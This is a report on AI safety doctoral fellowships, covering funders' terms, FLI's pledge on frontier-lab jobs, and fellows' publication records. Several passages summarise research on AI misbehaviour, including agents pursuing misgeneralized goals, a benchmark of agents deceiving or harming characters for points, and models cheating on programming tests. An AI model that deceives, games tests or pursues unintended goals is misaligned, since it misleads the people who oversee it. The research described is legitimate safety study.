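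According to FLI's call for its 2026 class, reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI, applicants had to submit a CV, a research statement of up to three pages and the names of up to three referees. FLI asked the referees to write a letter and complete a questionnaire. In the statement, applicants had to explain why they were interested in AI existential safety, give a technical specification of their research, and argue that it would reduce existential risk. Current PhD students also had to explain how they met FLI's condition of having no other funding for the work. FLI then interviewed a shortlist of applicants.

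A technical specification helps reviewers judge whether a student can do the work, but it suits some research better than others. A student who wants to build a benchmark can describe the tasks, the models and the scoring. A student who suspects that the field is asking the wrong questions may have only a rough idea of an alternative, even though FLI's definition explicitly includes that kind of criticism. Open Philanthropy's interest in careful reasoning gave such a student a better chance, at least in principle.

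FLI also requires all of a student's supervisors to confirm that they support the research, and a fellow who changes supervisor needs a new confirmation. First-year students who have not yet joined a research group need only one professor who is willing to take them on and support the research. The rule makes it less likely that fellows will find out too late that their supervisor wants them to work on something else. The confirmation is weaker evidence of good supervision, because a professor has good reason to accept a student who arrives with five years of funding. A more demanding funder could ask the professor how the group would help with the project and which of its members know the subject.

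Fellows send FLI a progress report of about a page each summer to show they are still eligible. *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, a forum post about an earlier round, gives the same requirement with a July 1 deadline. CAIF lets its fellows change their research plans as long as they stay within cooperative AI. Both arrangements catch a fellow who leaves the subject entirely, but a page a year won't reveal much about how good the research is.

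Open Philanthropy's last call gave students little time to prepare. Bergal posted it to a mailing list for women in machine learning on October 15, 2021, two weeks before applications closed, with letters of recommendation due a week after that. Students who had heard about the fellowship earlier had longer to find referees and plan their applications. A funder that wants to reach people outside its own circle could announce the deadline several months ahead and publish a few successful applications with the applicants' permission.

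## Deciding how independent fellows must be of AI companies

Some of the best-paid jobs open to a new PhD in AI safety are at the companies whose systems worry safety researchers most. FLI discourages its fellows from taking these jobs. Anyone who accepts its Buterin Fellowship now must promise to give away half their pay if they join certain AI companies soon afterwards. Other doctoral students get their funding from AI companies.

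### What FLI asks fellows to sign

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) applies its condition to companies that are racing to build AGI or ASI and are not "pushing for strong binding AI regulation". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, would far surpass people. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples, so the condition could cover other companies too. In principle, a company that campaigned hard for binding rules would be exempt even while it raced. FLI does not say who would decide whether a company is exempt.

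A fellow who takes a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship must donate half of their gross compensation each month, including any bonuses or stock options. This applies even to fellows who join a safety team. The fellow and FLI must agree on the charity. Fellows also confirm that they know FLI considers the move "a net negative for humanity", though they do not have to say they agree.

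The Future of Life Institute sets the same condition for its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, which pay $80,000 a year, but publishes no such condition for its US-China governance fellowships. Going by the published terms, a governance fellow could join OpenAI's policy staff and keep the whole salary, while a technical fellow who joined its safety staff could not.

FLI does not say when it introduced the condition. *AI existential safety fellowships*, the call for the class of 2024 that mmfli posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, does not mention it. That call, which had a PhD deadline of November 16, 2023, covered details such as the refund of application fees, so it would probably have mentioned a claim on half of a fellow's future pay if the condition had existed. By 2026 FLI was publishing the condition alongside its list of fellows.

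FLI also hasn't said whether earlier classes signed the condition. If it introduced the condition after choosing the class of 2024, only the five PhD fellows named in 2025 and 2026 would have signed as new recipients. FLI could also have asked existing fellows to accept new terms, but there is no sign that it did. So if a member of the class of 2022 now works at a frontier lab, that doesn't show that they broke a promise or are giving away half their salary. The condition may never have required a PhD fellow to give up anything, and no new students will sign it while the program is paused.

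### What the promise could cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a fellow joins one of the named companies straight after the PhD, on a salary of $300,000 plus $300,000 a year in stock. The fellow would owe $300,000 a year, half in cash and half in stock. Because FLI counts pay before tax, what the fellow keeps depends heavily on how the tax authorities treat donations. The table assumes a flat tax rate of 40 percent.

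| | No donation | Donation with full tax relief | Donation with no tax relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Donation | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Tax | $240,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| Left for the fellow | $360,000 | $180,000 | $60,000 |

Many countries limit the relief, so a real fellow's result would probably fall between those in the last two columns. Even $60,000 is more than FLI's $40,000 stipend. But part of the money might be in shares that the fellow can't sell, as is common at private companies. With full tax relief, the fellow would then have $30,000 in cash after the donation and the tax bill, and $150,000 in stock. Stock options are even harder to deal with because employers often forbid staff to transfer them.

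The wording also leaves open how long the donations last. FLI may have meant that anyone who starts such a job within two years of the fellowship must donate for as long as they hold it, or only until the two years are up. Over four years in this job, the donations would come to $1.2 million on the first reading and $600,000 on the second. Both figures far exceed the $200,000 that FLI pays in stipends over five years, which the donations would reach in eight months.

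A fellow who waits two years owes nothing, so someone could spend that time in a postdoctoral post or a job at a nonprofit, then join Anthropic on full pay. In practice, the condition works much like the cooling-off periods that some governments impose on officials who want to become lobbyists. Two years is a modest delay in an ordinary career, but it will seem long to a researcher who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made within five years.

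### Whether FLI could enforce it

FLI has published no procedure for checking a former fellow's pay, no penalty for breaking the promise and no way to settle a dispute over the charity. Fellows' agreements may include such terms. If they don't, FLI would rely mainly on fellows' consciences and concern for their reputations. It can easily find out where someone works, but it would need that person's help to learn their salary and the value of their stock.

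A court might treat the promise as part of a contract, since the fellow gets five years of funding in return. FLI would still have to decide whether to sue a young researcher over donations owed to somebody else. In California, where many of its fellows study, the law voids most contracts that restrain people from practicing their profession, so a judge might have to decide whether giving up half one's pay counts as such a restraint.

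The wording also has gaps. The two years run from "completing" the fellowship, so it is unclear what happens to a student who leaves the PhD early to join an AI company or interns at one over a summer. FLI does not rule itself out as the charity, so it could have a financial interest in enforcing the rule.

A funder that wanted a similar rule could fix most of these problems with a page of written terms. It could set an end date, cap total donations at the value of the award, rule out donations to itself, and ask for a donation receipt once a year. It could also name an outsider to decide which companies qualify. An applicant who wants to keep the option of working at an AI company should ask about these points in writing before accepting.

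The promise not to work at frontier labs may affect who applies more than what they do later. Students who already expect to work at one have good reason to look for other funding, while those who never would lose nothing by signing. If few signers later join these companies, that would therefore be weak evidence that the promise changed anyone's mind.

### The case for keeping fellows away

FLI's stated aim is a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A researcher with stock in an AI company loses money if regulators delay its products, and one who hopes to be hired there has reason to soften any criticism of it. Even honest researchers in these positions may find the company's arguments a little more persuasive than they otherwise would.

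Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024) by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry. The article also says that some people stay at frontier AI companies longer than they think they should, because the pay is high and often rewards those who stay.

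FLI's other argument is political, and its chair, Max Tegmark, explained it in October 2025. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (Tegmark, 2025) divides safety researchers into those who want their own company or country to reach superintelligence first, and as safely as possible, and those who want no race at all. Tegmark associates the first camp with voluntary commitments and the second with binding standards like those for medicines, which a company must prove safe before selling. FLI's two tests for a company follow the same division.

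Tegmark points out that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He invited the chief executive of every US frontier AI company to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence under present conditions, and none did. Someone at a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed but feared it would hurt his career. One anecdote can't show how common that fear is, but this is the kind of conflict FLI wants its fellows to avoid. Tegmark also warns that company funding does not reliably predict which camp a person belongs to.

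That warning weakens the case for FLI's rule, because the rule depends on the employer's politics, not the fellow's. A safety researcher who campaigned for binding regulation from inside Google DeepMind would owe as much as a colleague who campaigned against it. One reader of Tegmark's post on the forum LessWrong agreed that the disagreement was worth discussing but objected to asking people to pick a side and preferred to debate specific beliefs.

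Some critics of the labs object to more than conflicts of interest. The forum essay *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) argues that safety work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic is itself harmful. Its author doubts that safety researchers can keep up as engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. The essay also argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that colleagues who hear about a dangerous capability may be inspired to build it.

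### The case for working inside

80,000 Hours considers some safety jobs at frontier labs to be among the most valuable in the field. Lab employees may have stronger models, more computing power, better tools for experiments and more information than outsiders. Someone who writes a company's rules for releasing models can talk to the people who must follow them. Few university groups have any of these advantages, and they may not learn about a new model until the public does.

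Safety work inside a lab can also go straight into the systems people use. 80,000 Hours discusses the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers people prefer. This made models easier to control, but it also arguably sped up the whole field by making them more useful, which is what the critics complain of. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall even when it speeds up the field, but acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does.

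The organization endorses only some jobs at these companies. It thinks that most of them mainly accelerate AI, and it generally advises against work with that primary effect. It rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, because the person a company picks will probably do it better than the next candidate. It recommends judging each role separately and being willing to leave.

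FLI and 80,000 Hours agree on more than FLI's condition suggests. Both think that money distorts judgment and that most lab jobs speed up a dangerous technology. But 80,000 Hours thinks a good safety role can reduce risk even at a company that is making things more dangerous overall, while FLI thinks the harm of joining outweighs whatever the safety team achieves. FLI could be right if safety teams mostly reassure politicians and customers while the company builds what it would have built anyway. Its view is much less plausible if they change which models the company releases or how those models behave.

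### Evidence on what safety teams achieve

One apparent success is Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of 2023, which committed the company to stronger precautions as its models became more dangerous. 80,000 Hours believes that the policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within about a year. If so, safety staff at Anthropic helped change the rules at two competitors without any new law.

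According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), FLI's expert reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems crossed specified danger thresholds. A promise to pause is easy to make until the company has to keep it, so this counts seriously against the idea that safety staff can restrain their employers from inside.

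The reviewers' grades are harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave two of the nine companies a D+ for existential safety, gave one a D and failed the other six. These are poor results for companies that employ safety researchers, but we can't tell from them how the same companies would have done without those researchers. FLI also has a position to defend on this issue, even though it uses outside experts. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI failed. FLI therefore rates Anthropic considerably higher than xAI, but a fellow who joins either company gives up half of their pay.

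OpenAI is the clearest case of a safety team losing influence. Its superalignment team worked on how to control AI much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team that month, and by August Fortune was reporting an exodus of the company's safety researchers. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue the same research. His experience supports FLI's doubts about how much a safety team can do against its own management. It also shows that a researcher can leave in protest, though Leike still thought a frontier lab was the best place for the work.

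This evidence doesn't settle the argument. It would help to know how often safety teams have delayed a release or forced a change to a model, and what the companies would have done otherwise. Companies hold most of that information and have an interest in publicizing the cases that make them look good. The public evidence suggests that safety teams have real influence over methods and written policies, but much less over whether a company keeps a promise that has become expensive. This limited influence is a good reason for some researchers to stay independent, but a weaker reason to penalize every fellow who joins a safety team.

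### When the company pays for the PhD

OpenAI began offering money to graduate students in December 2023, five months before its superalignment team broke up. Its $10 million *Superalignment Fast Grants* program, announced with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, included a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. The $75,000 stipend was almost twice FLI's, and the research money was more than seven times FLI's $10,000 fund. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the program's funding came not from OpenAI but from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization.

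Students needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI was most interested in topics its own team favored, such as interpretability and using weak models to supervise stronger ones, but it was open to others. In its terms for applicants, OpenAI asked students only to send a short email each quarter and make their results public at the end. It hoped to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, not their universities, could decide how to spend it. Fellows could discuss their work with OpenAI researchers in a shared chat group and at planned office hours.

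In some ways this left a student freer than a normal research grant would. The published terms gave OpenAI no veto over publication and put no limits on later jobs. But the award lasted one year, and although OpenAI hoped to continue the program, it promised no renewal. Before publishing something that embarrassed the company, a student three years from graduating would have had to consider the effect on their next application, and perhaps on their chances of a job with the people in the chat group. FLI's five years of funding protect students better against that pressure.

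Neither the announcement nor the terms names the student winners, so the fellows are much harder to trace than those of the three main programs. The team's dissolution also shows a risk for students, since anyone whose award began in early 2024 would within months have lost the group that set up the program, even if the payments continued. OpenAI now runs a short OpenAI Safety Fellowship with its own staff as mentors.

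Several other companies pay for doctoral research without making safety the main purpose. *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, November 2026) announced $13 million from Google's charitable arm for 148 researchers, about $88,000 each, but did not explain what say Google has over their research. Amazon is more closely involved with the students it supports at MIT. Each has an Amazon scientist as a mentor and research liaison, according to *Nine MIT PhD students named Amazon AI Fellows* (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing).

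The security company Mace AI is funding one doctoral student at the University of Virginia in 2026–27, with an option to renew, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research*. The money is a gift, which normally gives a donor less control than a research contract, but the student will study the safety and interpretability of AI agents, and Mace AI's business is testing agents for weaknesses. A student considering an award like this should find out whether the company can see results before publication, and who would pay the stipend if the company did not renew.

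## Finding out where fellows published

Publications are the easiest part of a fellow's record to check, because almost every machine learning paper is free to read and lists its authors. But two careful people can get very different totals for the same fellow if, for example, one counts a preprint and its conference version as two papers, or credits each of a survey's 32 authors with a full paper. Comparing programs or repeating the count in a few years therefore requires fixed rules.

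### A procedure for counting

1. Start with the roster of 83 fellows. Count everyone, or draw names at random within each class. A hand-picked sample can show what fellows' records look like, but it can't give an average.
2. Collect each fellow's papers from dblp, a free bibliography of computer science, and compare them with the fellow's own website. Check for variant names. The fellow whom FLI calls Xin Cynthia Chen is "Xin Chen" in dblp's *Stephen Casper*, a list of papers by one of her co-authors, and many researchers share that name.
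3. Merge the versions of each paper. Titles often change between versions, so compare the authors and abstracts too. According to dblp's *Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks and his colleagues posted *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation* in 2019. A paper on the same subject by nearly the same team, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, appeared at ICML in 2022.
4. Date each paper by the year its venue published it, and sort the papers into those from before the award, during the fellowship and after the PhD. Keep the award year separate, because authors may have submitted a paper from that year before they heard about the award.
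5. Count first-author papers separately from the rest. The first author has usually done most of the work, and the last has often supervised it. Some theorists list authors alphabetically, so first place may mean nothing. dblp's *Aditi Raghunathan* includes a 2017 paper by Raghunathan, Gregory Valiant and James Zou, in that order.
6. Put each paper in one class: main conference, Findings, journal, workshop or competition, preprint only, or forum post. Findings is a companion series for papers that reviewers at language-processing conferences considered sound but the organizers did not choose for the main program.
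7. Ask two people to read the abstracts, without authors or venues, and decide which papers are about safety. Report how often they disagreed.
8. When adding up a whole program, count each paper once, however many fellows wrote it.

Step 7 is the hardest because the funders disagree about what counts as safety research. The readers could classify each paper under two definitions. The narrow definition would cover papers whose abstracts discuss keeping advanced AI under human control or preventing a catastrophe. The broad one would also cover work on reliability, misuse, interpretability and honesty. Publishing both totals would let people with either view use the count.

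Some papers will still be difficult to classify. Hendrycks and Collin Burns, who both became Open Philanthropy fellows, published two benchmarks together at ICLR in 2021. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* tests whether language models can predict people's ordinary moral judgments. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* is an exam in 57 subjects, and companies soon used it to advertise their models' abilities. Most readers would count the first as safety research and the second as a test of general ability.

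Hendrycks and another fellow, Alexander Pan, later gave a reason to doubt even that distinction. *Safetywashing*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper they wrote with colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. More capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks, so a developer could report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. A reader who classifies papers by abstract alone would miss this problem, so the count shows what researchers said they were studying but not whether their work made AI safer.

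### FLI's list of results

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists fifteen papers as results of its PhD fellowships. It credits eleven to the Jinesis AI Lab and groups the other four under the names of fellows. The table classes the papers by the venues FLI gives.

| Heading on FLI's list | Main conference | Findings | Workshop or smaller meeting | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Casper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
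| Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Yawen Duan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Jinesis AI Lab | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The event notice *Latest updates on AI safety work at Jinesis AI Lab* confirms that Jinesis is the research group of Zhijing Jin, a fellow in the class of 2022. Going by the list alone, every conference paper from FLI's program came from Jin's lab, and the other fellows together produced four preprints.

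FLI credits only five of the fifteen fellows on its August 2026 roster with papers. Pan and Erik Jones are not among them, but each had a first-author paper at ICML in 2023. Jones's was *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. Pan's introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures how often an AI agent playing text adventure games deceives or harms other characters to score points.

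The list also understates how much Casper published. It includes three of his papers, all from 2023 and marked as preprints. One of them, a survey of the limits of training on human feedback, came out that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal. dblp lists three more conference papers by Casper from 2023, at NeurIPS, EMNLP and SaTML, and four from later years.

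Jin's part is harder to assess. She is first author of one of the eleven Jinesis papers, *When to Make Exceptions*, which she presented at NeurIPS in 2022, only eight months after Open Philanthropy announced its half of her award. Eight of the others date from 2025, when much of the lab's work had students as first authors. The fellowship helped train the lab's leader, so it may have contributed to these papers, but she did not write them as a PhD student. The eleven are also only a selection, since Schmidt Sciences' *Zhijing Jin* credits her with more than 65 papers. Her lab's newsletter describes her as a faculty member at FLI from 2025, which may explain why FLI gives her group so much space.

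Two of the fifteen papers, the human feedback survey and *Accidental Vulnerability*, have since moved up a publication category, but FLI has not updated their entries. FLI lists *Accidental Vulnerability* as a workshop paper, but the Jinesis AI Lab newsletter places it at the IASEAI 2026 conference. The corrected list has five main conference papers, two Findings papers, one journal article, one IASEAI paper, three papers at workshops or smaller meetings, and three preprints.

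Some of the papers would also be hard to fit under FLI's own definition of AI existential safety. One is about how countries differ in moderating online content, and another is about whether language models lean toward democratic or authoritarian politics. Both subjects suit a lab concerned with AI and society, but neither has an obvious connection to human extinction.

### Twelve fellows

The sample includes fellows from every Open Philanthropy class and from FLI's classes of 2022 and 2023: Aditi Raghunathan, Andrew Ilyas, Dan Hendrycks, Ethan Perez, Collin Burns, Adam Gleave, Lauro Langosco, Erik Jenner, Stephen Casper, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan and Caspar Oesterheld. This nonrandom sample favors people who are well known in machine learning or AI safety, so the typical fellow has probably published less.

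The counts for Raghunathan, Hendrycks, Gleave and Casper cover everything on their dblp pages. Those pages end in December 2025 for the first two and in early 2026 for the others. The first table gives their main conference papers, with first-author papers in brackets.

| Fellow | Award year | Before that year | In that year | After that year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan | 2018 | 3 (3) | 2 (2) | 40 (1) | 45 (6) |
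| Hendrycks | 2020 | 7 (6) | 2 (2) | 24 (10) | 33 (18) |
| Gleave | 2022 | 3 (2) | 0 (0) | 8 (0) | 11 (2) |
| Casper | 2022 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 7 (2) | 9 (4) |
| All four | | 14 (12) | 5 (5) | 79 (13) | 98 (30) |

The second table covers all their work except theses.

| Fellow | Main conference | Findings | Workshop, competition or abstract | Journal | Preprint only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
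| Raghunathan | 45 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 64 |
| Hendrycks | 33 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 29 | 71 |
| Gleave | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 36 |
| Casper | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 30 | 48 |

The tables count papers in NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track, which has its own peer review, as main conference papers in every year. This adds four papers to Hendrycks's total. dblp lists the track separately for 2021 but puts later benchmark papers under NeurIPS. Gleave and Casper co-wrote *STACK* (AAAI 2026), so the 98 entries represent 97 different papers. dblp's *Adam Gleave* page, last updated in February 2026, has it only as a preprint, while Casper's list has the conference version.

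The counts in the preprint column are too high for two reasons. Almost half of those papers (47 of 97) date from 2025 or January 2026, and many may have been published at a venue since. None of the four lists includes a paper from NeurIPS 2025, although Raghunathan's and Hendrycks's were updated just after that conference. dblp also misses some workshops. It lists *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* as a preprint, but the *Stephen Casper* page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language research, lists it as a paper from the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop.

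Raghunathan has the highest share of main conference papers, at 70 percent, and Casper the lowest, at 19 percent. Many of Raghunathan's papers explain why a training method succeeds or fails, which is a standard topic for ICML and ICLR, and some, such as *Scaling Laws for Precision*, have no obvious safety purpose. Casper often writes about audits, regulation and open problems. Including journal papers raises his share of peer-reviewed work to 35 percent.

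Fellows write fewer first-author papers after the award because their roles change. Raghunathan finished her thesis in 2021 and has had 29 main conference papers since then, none as first author. On most of them she is listed last or near the end, where supervisors usually appear. Gleave was already in the fifth year of his PhD when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2022, and he finished that year. Attributing all his papers since the award to the fellowship would therefore include almost nothing he did as a student and a lot that he did afterwards with his own staff and collaborators.

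The next table lists peer-reviewed papers by the other eight fellows, found through co-authors' lists, dblp entries for Ilyas, and the papers described later in this section. The fellows may have published more, so a short entry does not mean that someone published little.

| Fellow | Award year | Peer-reviewed papers identified | First author on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | NeurIPS 2021, 2022 and 2024; ICML 2024; EC 2024 | None of these |
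| Ethan Perez | 2020 | TMLR 2025 | None of these |
| Collin Burns | 2021 | ICLR 2021 (two); NeurIPS benchmarks track 2021 (three); ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2023 |
| Lauro Langosco | 2022 | ICML 2022; TMLR 2023 and 2024 | ICML 2022 |
| Erik Jenner | 2022 | ICLR 2024; TMLR 2024 | None of these |
| Erik Jones | 2022 | ACL 2020; ICML 2023 | Both |
| Alexander Pan | 2022 | ICML 2023 and 2024; NeurIPS 2024; TMLR 2024 | ICML 2023 |
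| Caspar Oesterheld | 2023 | None by this route | |

These minimums can be well below the actual totals. The table has five of Ilyas's papers, two of them from dblp's *Andrew Ilyas*. But dblp numbers each person's conference and workshop papers in order, and his ICML 2024 paper is number 30 in a spring 2025 version of his list, so he has at least 30 such papers. Oesterheld appears in Gleave's list only as a co-author of a 2025 preprint on risks from multiple AI agents.

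### What safety research looked like to reviewers

Fellows usually published safety research at the main conferences by turning a broad worry into a narrow problem with a measurable answer. The papers below used a theorem, a video game, a mathematical distance, a simple classifier and a literature survey.

Raghunathan published *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* with Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang at ICLR in 2018, just before her award. Researchers kept defeating proposed defenses against tiny malicious changes to the pictures given to image classifiers, so her team wanted a guarantee covering every possible change up to a given size. Because computing the worst case exactly was too hard, they calculated a limit that the worst case could not exceed and trained the network to keep that limit low. For handwritten digits, they proved that no change of up to 10 percent of the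 brightness range in each pixel could push the error rate above 35 percent.

The network had only one hidden layer, so the result had limited practical use. Raghunathan extended the approach to deeper networks later in 2018. In 2020 she and a larger team, including researchers at Google DeepMind, made the calculation far more efficient. On one digit classifier not trained for certification, they raised the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer from 1 percent to 88 percent. These networks are still tiny compared with a modern language model, for which no comparable guarantee exists.

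*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2022) describes how an AI can stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent could still jump over obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents learned to collect keys and open chests in levels where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, the agents collected more than they could use.

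Shah and colleagues at DeepMind found more examples of goal misgeneralization later in 2022, including one in a large language model. Langosco's supervisor, David Krueger, has continued the work with other students. The Cooperative AI Foundation says one of them, Karim Abdel Sadek, was studying how the choice of training environments affects goal misgeneralization when it made him a fellow.

Gleave's *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (ICLR 2021) concerned systems that learn a goal from people. A developer needs to know how far the learned reward is from the intended one, but two reward functions can look different and still lead to the same behavior. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Gleave and his co-authors first removed such harmless differences by converting each reward to a standard form. They then measured the correlation, ρ, between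 the two rewards across a range of situations and defined the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites. They proved that a small distance limits how much worse an agent would do by optimizing the wrong reward, and in their experiments the distance predicted which learned rewards would train good agents.

At ICLR in 2024, Joar Skalse, Gleave, Jenner, the future CAIF fellow Sumeet Ramesh Motwani and others identified weaknesses in earlier measures, including Gleave's. They proposed a new family of measures, called STARC, that puts both an upper and a lower limit on the damage from optimizing the wrong reward. A large STARC distance guarantees that doing so would cause real harm in at least one situation, which Gleave's measure could not guarantee.

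In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (ICLR 2023), Burns and colleagues tested whether they could find out what a model represents as true without relying on what it writes. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and recorded the model's internal activity on both. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to assign each statement a probability of being true. The training used no correct answers, only the requirements that the two probabilities add up to about 1 and that they not both be 50 percent. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It stayed accurate when the team prompted a model to answer wrongly.

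Later work weakened this result considerably. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that many features other than truth satisfy the same two conditions. In their experiments, the probe often found whatever feature was most prominent, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. Casper co-authored another response, *Cognitive Dissonance* (EMNLP 2023), which examined why probes and written answers disagree. Probes were often better only because they were less overconfident about uncertain questions, so a disagreement was poor evidence that a model was lying. Researchers still use probes but can't assume that one trained without labels has found what the model "believes."

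Reviewers received the survey on FLI's list, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in a different form. Casper and 31 co-authors sorted the method's problems into those that arise in the people who rate answers, in the reward model that learns from the ratings, and in the AI that the reward model trains. They separated problems that better engineering might solve from those that would remain however well developers applied the method. For instance, people cannot reliably rate work that is too hard for them to check. They also proposed that companies disclose how they collect and use feedback.

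Five fellows worked on this survey: Casper, Anwar, Chen, Langosco and Rachel Freedman, who later joined CAIF's first class. Adding up each fellow's papers without removing duplicates would therefore count it five times. Training methods have changed since 2023, but the survey's main concern still applies. Developers now also reward models for passing automatic checks in mathematics and programming, which avoids unreliable human raters but gives models a different test to cheat on. Raghunathan's 2025 preprint *ImpossibleBench*, with Ziqian Zhong and Nicholas Carlini, measures this cheating using programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions.

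### The newer Cooperative AI fellows

CAIF named its first class of fellows in January 2025, so they have had little time to both begin and publish papers during the award. The table lists some of their work from 2025 and 2026.

| Fellow | Paper | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| Niklas Lauffer | *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* | AAMAS 2025 |
| Niklas Lauffer | *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* | NeurIPS 2025 |
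| Zora Che | *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* | TMLR 2025 |
| Chandler Smith, Niklas Lauffer and Sumeet Ramesh Motwani | *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Preprint, 2025 |
| Emanuel Tewolde | *CoopEval* | ICML 2026 |
| Emanuel Tewolde | *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* | Preprint |

Lauffer's NeurIPS paper addresses a flaw in how researchers look for weaknesses in teams of agents. They usually train one agent to make its partner fail, but in a cooperative game the agent can do that most easily by sabotaging itself, which teaches the partner nothing useful. In Lauffer's solution, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, each agent maximizes its own reward in a modified version of the game, and the researchers steer it toward the partner's weaknesses by influencing how the other players learn. The team used this method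 to train more robust and varied agents in several standard games.

CoopEval deals more directly with the kind of language model agents that companies now sell. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde presents it as a way to compare mechanisms that might keep such agents cooperating in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Designers of multi-agent systems could use the comparison to choose which rules and tools to provide.

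Fellows don't always publish on CAIF's subject. In *Publications*, Lauffer lists two further papers as submitted to ICML 2026, one on training language model agents by imitation and one on a benchmark for long programming tasks. Neither title mentions cooperation. According to his CV, he also published papers at ICML in 2023 and NeurIPS in 2024, before the award. The AAMAS conference took place in May 2025, so he and his co-authors must have submitted their AAMAS paper before CAIF announced his fellowship or very soon after.

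### Whether fellowships moved safety research into peer-reviewed venues

In the mid-2010s, people worried about advanced AI published much of their thinking on blogs, on forums and in reports from small institutes. Safety papers are now common at the leading conferences, and fellows wrote many of them, but the fellowships may not have caused this change.

The timing counts against this, because the four fellows with full counts had already published fourteen main conference papers before their award years, twelve of them as first author. Hendrycks had published on detecting unfamiliar inputs since 2017, and Gleave had two first-author papers at ICLR on reward learning and the failures of trained agents. Jones published an ACL paper with Raghunathan two years before FLI chose him. Langosco and his colleagues posted the first version of their goal misgeneralization paper in 2021, about a year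 before his award.

One would expect fellows to publish well even if the fellowship had no effect on their work, because the funder selects them partly for academic excellence. Chris Maddison and Noam Brown had both already won best paper awards at NIPS when Open Philanthropy chose its first class of fellows.

Hendrycks's record is the most favorable to the fellowship. He had four first-author conference papers in 2019, two in 2020 (the year of his award), and eight in 2021. The increase could be due to the fellowship freeing him from other duties. It could also be the normal peak of a productive PhD, combined with the new NeurIPS benchmarks track, which accepted four of the eight papers.

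His list also shows which work stayed outside peer review. He published benchmarks and methods at conferences, but his broader arguments about risk mostly remained preprints, including *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. His research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2022), also remained a preprint. It divides the field into making systems withstand hazards, detecting hazards, giving models safe aims, and reducing risks in the wider systems around them. Conferences have no obvious place for such a paper, and authors who want to influence researchers quickly may not care. dblp lists no venue for a 2016 preprint by Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, but Google and OpenAI used GELU, the component it introduced, in some of their best-known early language models.

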